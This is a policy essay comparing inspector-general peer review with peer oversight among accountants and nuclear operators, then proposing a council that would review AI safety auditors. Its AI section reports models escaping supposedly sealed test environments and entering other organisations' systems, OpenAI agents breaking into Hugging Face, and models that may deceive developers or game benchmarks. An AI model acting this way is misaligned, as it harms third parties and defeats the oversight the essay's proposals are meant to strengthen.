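Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* considers a larger change, moving the IGs out of the executive branch. OMB would then lose control of their money, and the President could no longer dismiss them at will. But IGs get much of their information because they work inside the agencies and have a legal right to records. Agencies would probably resist investigators who worked for Congress, and courts might not let such investigators keep police powers. The IGs would also depend on the majority party in Congress, which has its own reasons to dislike some findings.

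GAO works for Congress, but its independence still depends partly on the President, who nominates its head, the Comptroller General, for a single 15-year term. Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's Deputy Director for Management, who by law is also CIGIE's executive chair. Greenblatt (2026) argues in *Sinister Plot to Install 'Project 2025' Operative Is Busted* that the Senate rushed the search, and reports Democrats' complaints that the commission meant to propose candidates had less than 24 hours to do so. A Senate committee scheduled Ueland's confirmation hearing for November 19, 2026. If the Senate confirms him, an official from OMB, which closed CIGIE, will be responsible for the Yellow Book and for GAO's audits of the Integrity Committee.

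## How peer oversight has worked among accountants and nuclear operators

Researchers have little to test CIGIE's peer reviews against, because nearly every office passes and an agency cannot replace its inspector general's office with a better-rated one. Accounting firms have also reviewed one another for decades. Because they can lose clients and face lawsuits over bad audits, researchers have been able to check whether their ratings were informative. Nuclear power companies review one another too, under much stronger pressure to act on the results.

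### A programme in which firms chose their reviewers

The accountants' programme began as an alternative to government inspection. After accounting frauds at Equity Funding and Penn Central in the 1970s, a congressional subcommittee called for GAO, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a new agency to inspect audit firms. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, responded in 1977 with voluntary peer reviews, but too few firms joined. According to *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein 2016), a survey of 47 studies, AICPA members voted down compulsory reviews once, then accepted them in January 1988 after the SEC threatened to start its own inspections.

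From then on, a firm that audited public companies had a review every three years. The reviewers interviewed staff, read a sample of audit files and gave an opinion on the firm's quality control system, much as one OIG does for another. A firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, go through an association of accounting firms, or pick another firm, as more than nine in ten did. The AICPA's main restriction was that two firms could not review each other, and CIGIE has the same rule for OIGs.

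Löhlein cites a 2006 survey by Russell and Armitage in which almost half the firms admitted working on the files selected for review before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose the audits for review themselves, and most of those firms picked ones that were unlikely to draw criticism. In 2002 the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the programme, acknowledged that many people summed it up as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours".

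Peer review among accounting firms had lost its credibility by the time Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. In December 2001 Deloitte & Touche gave a clean review to its rival Arthur Andersen, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron, the energy company whose collapse exposed a large accounting fraud. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect public companies' auditors. Peer review continued for audits of private companies.

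### Did the ratings track audit quality?

If peer ratings carry information, clients should leave firms that are rated poorly. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested this with 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, one per firm. They excluded Andersen, whose review came as the Enron scandal was breaking. They counted the public-company clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review, ignoring cases where the auditor resigned.

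A "clean" opinion listed no weaknesses, while an "unmodified" one could list weaknesses that were significant but not serious. Reviewers gave a "modified" or "adverse" opinion for anything worse.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
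| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinion and client changes in the year before the review, which suggests that clients were not just leaving firms they already knew to be poor. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen, such as poor internal monitoring, and not to visible ones, although Hilary and Lennox had to judge which weaknesses clients could see. The main limitation is that the result depends on a small number of firms. Three-quarters of the firms studied had no net change in clients, and only 41 received one of the two bad opinions.

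The number of clients a firm has measures its reputation, which may differ from the quality of its audits. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) went further by using the private records of a company that sells liability insurance to audit firms. The paper treated lawsuits and malpractice claims as signs of failed audits, and found more of them at firms where peer reviewers had listed more weaknesses. Firms with unfavourable reviews were also more likely to have overworked staff and risky clients. Claims are an imperfect measure, because people usually sue over an audit only after losing money, and the data covered only firms insured by one company.

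The PCAOB seems to have started its inspections with the firms that peer reviewers had criticised. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, compared 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007 with 545 PCAOB reports. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12 percent of those inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in the next two years. PCAOB inspectors also reported more weaknesses at the criticised firms. That supports the peer reviewers' judgment, though an inspector who has read a bad peer review may look harder.

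Not every researcher found that peer ratings tracked quality. Lennox and Pittman cite work by Gunny and Zhang, who found that companies reported less reliable earnings if PCAOB inspectors had found accounting violations at their auditor, but found no such link with the auditor's peer reviews. Löhlein also lists conflicting results on whether taking part in peer review made firms comply better with accounting rules. The findings probably differ partly because the studies measured quality differently. A company's earnings depend on its own managers as well as its auditor, so an auditor can do competent work for clients with poor accounts.

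#### Friendly and unfriendly reviewers

Lennox and Pittman also found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad review. In the 907 cases where they could see whether a firm kept its reviewer for the next review, 18 of the 26 firms with a modified or adverse opinion changed reviewers (69 percent), compared with 283 of the other 881 (32 percent). Firms may have fallen out with their reviewers for other reasons, and there was only weak statistical evidence that switching led to better opinions.

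Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared firms' peer reviews with the PCAOB's later reports on the same firms. Firms that chose their own reviewers, or reviewers with whom they probably had earlier ties, tended to get peer opinions more favourable than their PCAOB reports. This is the most direct evidence that some peer reviews were too lenient. But the comparison depends on PCAOB reports being a steady benchmark, and Anantharaman found that firms inspected later tended to receive milder reports.

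Reviewers who knew the reviewed firm's industries were less likely to be generous, and reviewers from the same area were harsher than the PCAOB later was. Hilary and Lennox had also found that direct competitors, meaning two national firms or two firms within 50 miles of each other, gave worse opinions. A competitor may know the local business better, or may hope to win clients who leave after a bad review. Anantharaman's evidence favours the expertise explanation, and Hilary and Lennox point out that none of the firms disputed its review in its written reply. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm that had picked its reviewer had less reason to disagree publicly. In contrast, 86 firms disagreed in writing with PCAOB inspectors, whom they could not pick.

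The favourable and unfavourable studies are compatible because they mostly address different questions. Hilary and Lennox tested whether firms with worse ratings were worse than firms with better ones, as did Casterella and colleagues. Anantharaman tested whether the ratings were too high. Reviewers can be generous to nearly everyone and still give their worst marks to the worst firms. Only 4 percent of the 1,001 firms received a modified or adverse opinion, close to the 5 percent of CIGIE audit reviews that ended below a pass between 2006 and 2010. The accounting evidence therefore suggests that a poor CIGIE rating should worry Congress more than a good one should reassure it.

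The accountants also published more detail in their ratings. More than half of the reviews listed at least one weakness, though most of those firms still received an unmodified opinion. Clients could therefore tell a firm with no listed weaknesses from one that passed despite them. A reader who sees only an OIG's rating cannot do this.

### What inspection changed

Under the PCAOB, audit firms no longer choose their reviewers. The PCAOB hires its own inspectors, who in 2004 averaged 12 years' experience in public practice and could not work for an audit firm at the same time. Fees on public companies fund the PCAOB, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others every three years.

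Clients nevertheless learned less from PCAOB reports than from peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman found that the weaknesses listed in PCAOB reports did not predict which firms gained or lost clients the following year. They attribute this to what the reports leave out. In peer reviews, clients had reacted mostly to the overall rating and to criticisms of a firm's quality control system. The PCAOB gives no overall rating, and by law it keeps its quality control criticisms secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Peer reviews also became less useful to public companies after 2004, when the AICPA narrowed them to audits of private clients.

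Experienced partners at large firms complained that PCAOB inspectors understood the firms' methods less well than internal reviewers did. The partners had an interest in criticizing their inspectors, but other researchers had also found cases in which inspectors overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or reached a wrong conclusion because they lacked experience in the field. CIGIE's reviewers avoid this problem because they do the same work as the people they review. If Congress replaced them with permanent inspectors, it would have to find people who know federal auditing and do not hope to return to an OIG.

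Between the 2002 law and the end of 2007, 103 firms reported that they were giving up public-company audits. One study found that the small firms that left in 2002 and 2003 did so mainly to avoid the PCAOB. Firms with bad peer opinions were the most likely to drop out of the peer review programme once PCAOB inspections began. A voluntary programme therefore tends to lose the members that most need it, but OIGs cannot leave their audit reviews.

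#### A regulator rereads the audits

Oversight of the auditors of employee benefit plans, such as company pension funds, still depends largely on peer review. The Labor Department, which protects plan members, has checked the auditors' work by rereading a sample of audits. Its *Audit Quality Study* (2023) found major deficiencies in 30 percent of audits for plan years beginning in 2020. The Journal of Accountancy's *DOL report points out deficiencies in employee benefit plan audits* gives the sample size as 307 audits and the rate in the department's 2015 report as 39 percent.

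These rates are not directly comparable with the 4 percent of firms that received bad opinions around 2000, because peer reviewers rate the whole firm and benefit plans are a specialised field in which many firms do little work. Still, if three in ten audits have major deficiencies, a passing firm can easily produce a bad audit. Firms that belonged to the AICPA's voluntary centre for benefit plan auditors did better. They may have learned from the centre, or more careful firms may have been more likely to join.

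In 2015 the U.S. Department of Labor asked Congress for a "meaningful enforcement mechanism". According to the Journal of Accountancy, its proposals included the power to fine auditors and set their qualifications, and working with the AICPA to make peer review more responsive. No one has tested CIGIE's peer reviews by rereading a random sample of audits from offices that passed.

### How nuclear operators review one another

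In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The accident convinced power companies that one badly run plant could end public support for all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes INPO employees and experienced staff on loan from other power companies. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are meant to go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Because the team watches people work, it can see whether they follow procedures on the job, which an OIG's reviewers cannot learn from finished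 files.

INPO does not publish the ratings. It gives the report to the company, and staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, may also read it. When a public interest group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) that the NRC could withhold them because the industry had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. This confidentiality lets operators speak fairly openly to the reviewers, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its rating.

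The ratings still matter because the chief executives see them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO from the inside, describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president discusses the plants' standing with the executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant could ruin. The companies also have a financial incentive to do well, because the mutual insurer that covers their plants, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

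Peer pressure did not work on every company. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left in 1988. In Rees's account, INPO depends on the NRC's power to close a plant, though INPO's staff would rather settle problems before the NRC has to use it.

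#### Has it made plants safer?

Plants have become much more reliable since INPO began, and INPO probably helped, but no one can say by how much. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and no more than about one a year by the late 1990s. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Davis and Wolfram (2012) linked a further improvement of about 10 percent in plants' operating performance to the deregulation of electricity markets and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners.

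Its reviewers have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through several inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. Outside reviewers who visit every two years rely on the staff to report what looks wrong, and at Davis-Besse managers had put production ahead of finding the source of the leak.

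### Who picks the reviewer

In accounting, leniency shows most clearly in the choice of reviewer. CIGIE's matching rules deal with this better than the AICPA's did, because an office cannot drop a strict reviewer after a bad review. But the effect of earlier relationships, which Anantharaman found, is harder to guard against among offices that often work together.

INPO also has permanent staff, a safeguard that CIGIE lacks. They visit many plants, so they can apply one standard to all of them, and they do not work for any of the companies. Each CIGIE review is done by a single office, which may never have reviewed that kind of office before. One OIG has proposed that a single mixed team carry out most of each year's reviews, which would bring CIGIE closer to INPO. The accounting studies also suggest that CIGIE should match offices by subject as well as size, so that, for example, one financial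 regulator's OIG reviews another's. But offices in the same field are also more likely to depend on each other for help, so reviewers could have more expertise but be more reluctant to criticise.

### Whether one member's failure harms the others

Nuclear operators had a strong reason to discipline a careless colleague, since another accident could have closed everyone's plants. Accountants had a weaker reason, because a firm could gain from a rival's failure. When Andersen collapsed, its rivals picked up its clients, so Hilary and Lennox left those gains out of their counts. The whole profession suffered later, when Congress ended self-regulation for auditors of public companies.

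Nuclear companies in INPO's early years mostly had their own territories and did not compete for customers, so they could share embarrassing information safely. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended in 2011 that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled on INPO, but noted that they competed with each other and guarded their methods more closely than nuclear companies did. Among accountants, however, reviewers who competed with the firm they were reviewing were stricter.

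IGs do not compete for clients, and one IG's misconduct can hurt the rest, since OMB justified the 2025 cutoff by calling IGs in general corrupt. But a shared reputation can also give IGs a reason to keep quiet, as when SIGAR did not mention another office's missing records in its published review. INPO avoids part of this conflict by keeping its findings private while making sure the chief executives hear them. IGs have to publish their peer review results, so a reviewer who finds a serious problem must either embarrass a colleague publicly or describe the problem more gently.

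Private reporting would work only if someone could act on the reports. A nuclear plant with a poor rating pays more for insurance, but IGs have no equivalent insurer, and CIGIE cannot raise an office's contribution for failing a review.

### Who stands behind the peers

Outside authorities made peer review more serious in both professions. The SEC's threat of government inspection led the AICPA's members to accept compulsory reviews, and the NRC's order shutting down Peach Bottom gave INPO its opportunity there. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* reports a similar view among audit inspectors, who said auditors respond to them mainly because of public disclosure and enforcement powers, along with the inspectors' authority and record of finding deficiencies.

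The supervisor also needs secure funding. The AICPA, which paid for the Public Oversight Board, withdrew the money in a dispute over how far the board's authority went. Congress made the PCAOB's funding harder to cut off by giving it its own fees. OMB refused to let CIGIE spend money from its revolving fund, which had looked similarly safe.

CIGIE's investigative reviews have a backstop similar to the NRC, because the Attorney General can suspend an office's law enforcement powers. An office that fails an audit review faces publicity and questions from Congress, but no one can take away its right to audit.

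The Integrity Committee has the weakest outside support. The NRC can judge a nuclear operator whose reports are not about the NRC, but IGs investigate the President and agency heads, among others. GAO comes closest to being a neutral supervisor, but it cannot order CIGIE or the President to act.

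## What a joint body of AI safety auditors could copy

A small group of organisations now audits the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and no one has the regular job of reviewing the auditors. A joint body like CIGIE is one way they could review each other. But unlike IGs, AI auditors may compete for clients, take money from the companies they audit, and hold one company's trade secrets while working for its rival.

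### Who audits AI developers

The companies' own staff do much of the testing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised to have an internal team confirm that its safety controls work, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent board committee receive the reports. The internal team does roughly what an OIG does inside an agency, but no equivalent of the Inspector General Act protects its members from the executives whose work they check.

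Under the voluntary accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". CIGIE's peer reviewers ask much the same about an OIG's quality control. The question has a similar limit here, because a company's controls can work as intended and still be too weak to contain a dangerous model. The accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet to work out standards among themselves.

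Governments test some models too. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute's British counterpart had tested one of Anthropic's models before release that June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June 2026 order asks companies for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The 2024 agreements cover model testing and do not make either institute responsible for judging private evaluators' work.

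State legislators have paid more attention to the auditors. California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors, where people can also report an auditor's misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. Audits under such laws would increase the demand for auditors, and so the number of organisations that need checking. Even with a register, someone still has to review the auditors' work.

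### The embedded evaluators

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models that a company chose to show them. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give them "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trains its models, and verify that staff followed safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

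By late November the two companies had arrangements with six organisations, one of which, the nonprofit METR, works with both:

| Laboratory | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with six staff inside the company |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture | Evaluate models and try to break their safeguards |
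| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and test the monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review the company's own alignment evaluations over six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms for outside evaluators differ a good deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. SecureBio is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. METR is in the highest, where Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR's staff have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except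 to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture.

OpenAI kept more control. In many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team and decides which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A researcher complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise.

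### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluation can itself do damage. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that these environments were supposed to be sealed. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

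A peer reviewer could help prevent such accidents without settling any deep question about AI. The reviewer would ask who confirmed that the environment was sealed, whether anyone outside the test team checked, and who would have noticed a model getting out. As with many questions on CIGIE's checklists, the reviewer would look for a document that answers them.

Incident investigators need checking too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers. A peer reviewer could have checked a sample of the agents' conclusions against the original records.

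METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant in METR's position would probably have to withdraw from the audit. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces similar links through other evaluators' boards, donors and former employers. These ties make it harder for outsiders to trust a favourable finding, though they do not show that any particular finding was wrong.

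Bak-Coleman writes about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that is the closest thing this field has to a CIGIE. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company, and have the same access as its highly privileged employees. The Forum also has a written standard, AEF-1, which some evaluators have adopted. The signatories want someone to enforce conditions like these but do not say who should do it.

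Other proposals deal with the audits themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such audits as outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using information the company does not publish. They suggest four levels of assurance, from short audits of a system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for related businesses such as the safety certifier UL Solutions.

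### Shared standards without a Yellow Book

Much of the Yellow Book, including its rules on independence, supervision and documentation, applies to audits of any subject. A joint body could adopt those rules almost unchanged and add one about sealing test environments.

The rest of an audit depends on criteria, meaning agreed statements of what the auditor should find if all is well. Financial auditors have accounting rules for this, but AI auditors have very few agreed criteria. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned in training to do well on benchmarks. Two competent auditors could therefore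 follow every rule and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that no model has attempted to do so in internal use. A peer reviewer could judge whether the evidence in the evaluators' file supports the verdict on each claim. A company may choose only claims it expects to be verified, so the reviewer should also ask which claims the evaluators wanted to test but could not.

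It also matters who writes the rules. The Comptroller General, who heads none of the offices under review, issues the Yellow Book. Under the accord, the audited companies will write standards together. AEF-1 comes from evaluators, and Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it is too lenient towards them. In his reading, its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and it lets donors to an evaluator hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A joint body could have a board of people who work for neither laboratories nor auditors approve its standards and revise the technical parts every year while the methods are still changing.

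### Scheduled reviews among eight bodies

CIGIE sets the peer review schedule and names each reviewer, so an office cannot choose a friendly one. AI auditors could copy this directly, but they would need a cycle shorter than three years. Transluce's first assignment at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, so a reviewer who came three years later would probably be judging methods that the auditor had abandoned. A review every year, or after an auditor's first assignment at each laboratory, would make more sense.

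Finding a reviewer is much harder. Suppose eight auditing bodies form a council and one of them, Alder, is due for review. Alder carried out the last review of another member, Birch, so CIGIE's rule bars Birch from reviewing Alder. That leaves six possible reviewers.

Three of those six, Cedar, Elm and Fir, audit the same laboratory as Alder. They may want Alder's contract, and if they found that Alder had missed a danger there, people would ask whether they had missed it too. If the council bars them, only Hazel, Maple and Oak remain.

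| Reviewers left after each rule | Council of 8 | CIGIE, with 74 members |
|---|---|---|
| The body does not review itself | 7 | 73 |
| It is not reviewed by the body it last reviewed | 6 | 72 |
| Three more bodies have a conflict of interest | 3 | 69 |

CIGIE also tries to match offices by size and legal powers, so in practice it chooses from fewer than 69. Even so, an office there is unlikely to be reviewed soon by one it has just criticised. Suppose Hazel gives Alder a poor rating. CIGIE's rule stops Alder from reviewing Hazel until someone else has reviewed Alder. After that, if Hazel also has three possible reviewers, including Alder, a random draw would pick Alder one time in three, compared with about one in 70 at CIGIE.

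Hazel, Maple and Oak all work for rivals of the laboratory that Alder audits. Alder's files may describe that laboratory's unreleased models, so it has reason to refuse all three as reviewers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed preventing a team embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the laboratories applied that rule to peer reviewers, and bodies that share Alder's laboratory were also barred, nobody could review Alder.

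The six evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same problem. METR works with both laboratories, and each of the other five works with at least one of them, so the conflict rule would leave METR without a reviewer. Apollo Research would have two possible reviewers, SecureBio and Accenture, but neither specialises in Apollo's subject, models that deceive their developers.

One solution is a small permanent team of reviewers who don't audit laboratories themselves, similar to the staff of the nuclear operators' institute. They would sign the same confidentiality terms with every laboratory, read the files on the laboratory's premises and wait a fixed period before taking a job at one. Reviewing eight bodies every three years would mean fewer than three reviews a year, too few to occupy the team, but reviewing each body every year would keep it reasonably busy.

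Peer reviewers will need a right to see the audit files. CIGIE's reviewers request files from another federal office, but someone reviewing an AI safety audit would also need the laboratory's permission, because the laboratory owns much of the evidence. Members could agree to include a clause in every audit contract that gives peer reviewers access on the same terms as the auditor.

### Published ratings

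A joint body could use CIGIE's three ratings, but it should also publish the weaknesses found in auditors that pass. Nearly every OIG passes, and an AI auditor that passed would surely mention it to laboratories choosing whom to hire. Listing the weaknesses would let the public tell a strong auditor from one that barely passed, as the accountants' published reviews did.

Readers may also take an auditor's pass in peer review as a verdict on the laboratory. An auditor can do careful work and still learn little if the company restricts access. Apollo, for example, may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A peer reviewer should check that the auditor described such limits honestly.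 The levels that Brundage and his co-authors propose would help because an auditor could state the level it reached and the reviewer could confirm or correct it.

Ratings are more contentious among rival firms than among IGs. A firm that gives a competitor a low rating may win its client, and the competitor will suspect that was the motive. Among accountants, reviewers did give worse opinions to direct competitors. An auditor who disputes a rating should therefore be able to appeal to people outside the industry. CIGIE sends disputes over investigative reviews to a committee of IGs, but a council of eight would struggle to find enough members with no interest in the outcome.

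The laboratory should be able to remove trade secrets from the review report before publication, but not change the rating. Peer reviewers, like METR at Anthropic, should be able to dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what it hides.

### Complaints about auditors

Parts of the Integrity Committee's intake process are worth copying, including a public address for complaints, a record of each case, and outsiders who help sort the cases. A joint body could also have a second person read complaints marked frivolous, a check that GAO found the committee had dropped.

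The most useful complaints would often come from employees of the laboratories, who can see when an auditor overlooks something or accepts a favour, but they take a risk by speaking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

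A private council would lack the Office of Special Counsel's legal authority to investigate retaliation. It could still accept anonymous complaints, require its members to protect sources, and ask laboratories to agree in the audit contract that employees may contact it. A laboratory that broke the agreement would face bad publicity, but the employee might still lose their job, and only legislators can offer stronger protection.

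The council would also need to cover everyone who signs or materially shapes a finding. The Integrity Committee covers only heads and senior staff, but a junior researcher may run an AI auditor's decisive test. Everyone covered should have to report job offers from the laboratory. Bak-Coleman identifies the lack of such a requirement as one of the gaps in AEF-1.

A laboratory might also use the complaints process to harass a strict auditor, much as an agency head could harass an IG. The council should therefore publish how many complaints come from laboratories and how many it substantiates.

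### Investigations

CIGIE's practice of borrowing investigators from another member would work poorly for a joint body of AI safety auditors. The Integrity Committee has trouble finding a willing office among more than 70. A council of eight might have three candidates, all small and short of staff, after excluding rivals for the same contract.

The council could instead keep investigators on contract, such as former auditors, lawyers and engineers with no current tie to a laboratory. As a paying client, it could insist on progress reports. GAO's criticisms of the Integrity Committee suggest that investigators should also state their independence in writing and submit a plan, and that the panel deciding the case should rule on every allegation and explain any disagreement with the investigators.

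Much of the evidence would be inside the audited laboratory. If an auditor had softened a report to please the company, the company would have reason to keep investigators out. Under Apollo's present terms, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. Those exceptions could cover almost any document an investigator wanted. The audit contract would have to require the laboratory to preserve the records and let a cleared investigator read them.

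### Penalties and competition law

The Integrity Committee sends its findings to the appointing authority. For an AI auditor, the closest equivalent is the laboratory that hired it, which may want to keep a lenient auditor or use the findings to dismiss a strict one. A council would do better to publish substantiated findings and send them to the independent board committee that each company promised under the accord. It could also send them to states that register auditors.

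The council could also suspend or expel a member. CIGIE cannot do this because its members belong by statute. Expulsion would harm an AI auditor only if membership were valuable. If a law, an insurer or the laboratories required audits to come from members in good standing, losing that status could put an auditor out of business.

Stronger penalties carry greater risk under competition law. In the 1970s, an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped draft an interpretation of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code, and the interpretation made a smaller rival's product look unsafe. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done. An auditor expelled by a panel of competitors could make a similar claim. Written criteria, decision-makers who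 do not compete with the accused, and a right of appeal would reduce the risk.

Competition law could also restrict what members do together against laboratories, a problem IGs don't have because they sell nothing. The most effective step would be a joint promise not to audit any company that refuses, for instance, private interviews with staff, so that no laboratory could get easier terms by switching evaluators. But competitors who agree not to deal with a customer may be organising an illegal boycott, whatever their motives. Members could more safely publish the same minimum terms and let each decide whether to insist on them, or ask Congress for an exemption.

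### Who would pay

AI auditors could pay for a council from their own budgets, as CIGIE's members do, though much of that money would originally come from the laboratories. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies also run a joint business group. The Forum's letter opposes such commercial ties. Some nonprofits would use their own funding for pilots at Anthropic, which avoids payment by the audited company but raises the question of their donors' influence.

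If members paid in proportion to their audit income, the auditor with the largest contracts from AI laboratories would contribute the most. Its withdrawal could cripple the council just as it was preparing a critical review. Equal contributions would reduce that risk but would be harder for small nonprofits to afford.

A levy that the laboratories had to pay whatever the council found would be a steadier source of funding. Public companies pay for the inspection of their auditors through a similar fee. Only a statute can make such a fee compulsory, and laboratories could stop paying a voluntary one. The council could partly protect itself by collecting two years' funding in advance and holding it in an account that no member, laboratory or government office can freeze, since OMB closed CIGIE while its fund was full.

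### The case against a joint body

The council might be premature. If nobody knows how to measure the main risks, peer reviewers will spend their time on whatever they can check, such as signatures and file dates. Auditors may then choose familiar methods over better ones that a reviewer might not recognise. These problems are a serious objection to detailed technical ratings, but less so to checks on independence, record-keeping and sealed test environments, which do not depend on new science.

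Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot revoke. Peer review would not change either fact. An auditor with an excellent rating would still be working on the laboratory's terms, and the rating might persuade the public that somebody had the company under control. The council could partly address this by reporting on those terms, for example in a yearly table of which laboratories allowed private interviews or publication without the laboratory's approval. Such reporting would be useful even if the council rated nobody.

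Members may also be too alike to judge one another impartially. Bak-Coleman describes organisations that share donors and employ people who have moved between them or come from the laboratories. Conrad Stosz, the Forum's chair, works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. CIGIE has the same weakness, since IGs share a profession and a reputation, but its 74 members come from agencies that do very different work. In a council of eight, one strained friendship could affect several reviews.

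Reviewing another evaluator would also take METR's experts away from examining models, at a time when both laboratories are asking for more of their work. A reviewer from outside the small circle of evaluators would take up less of the field's time, but would also know less about the field.

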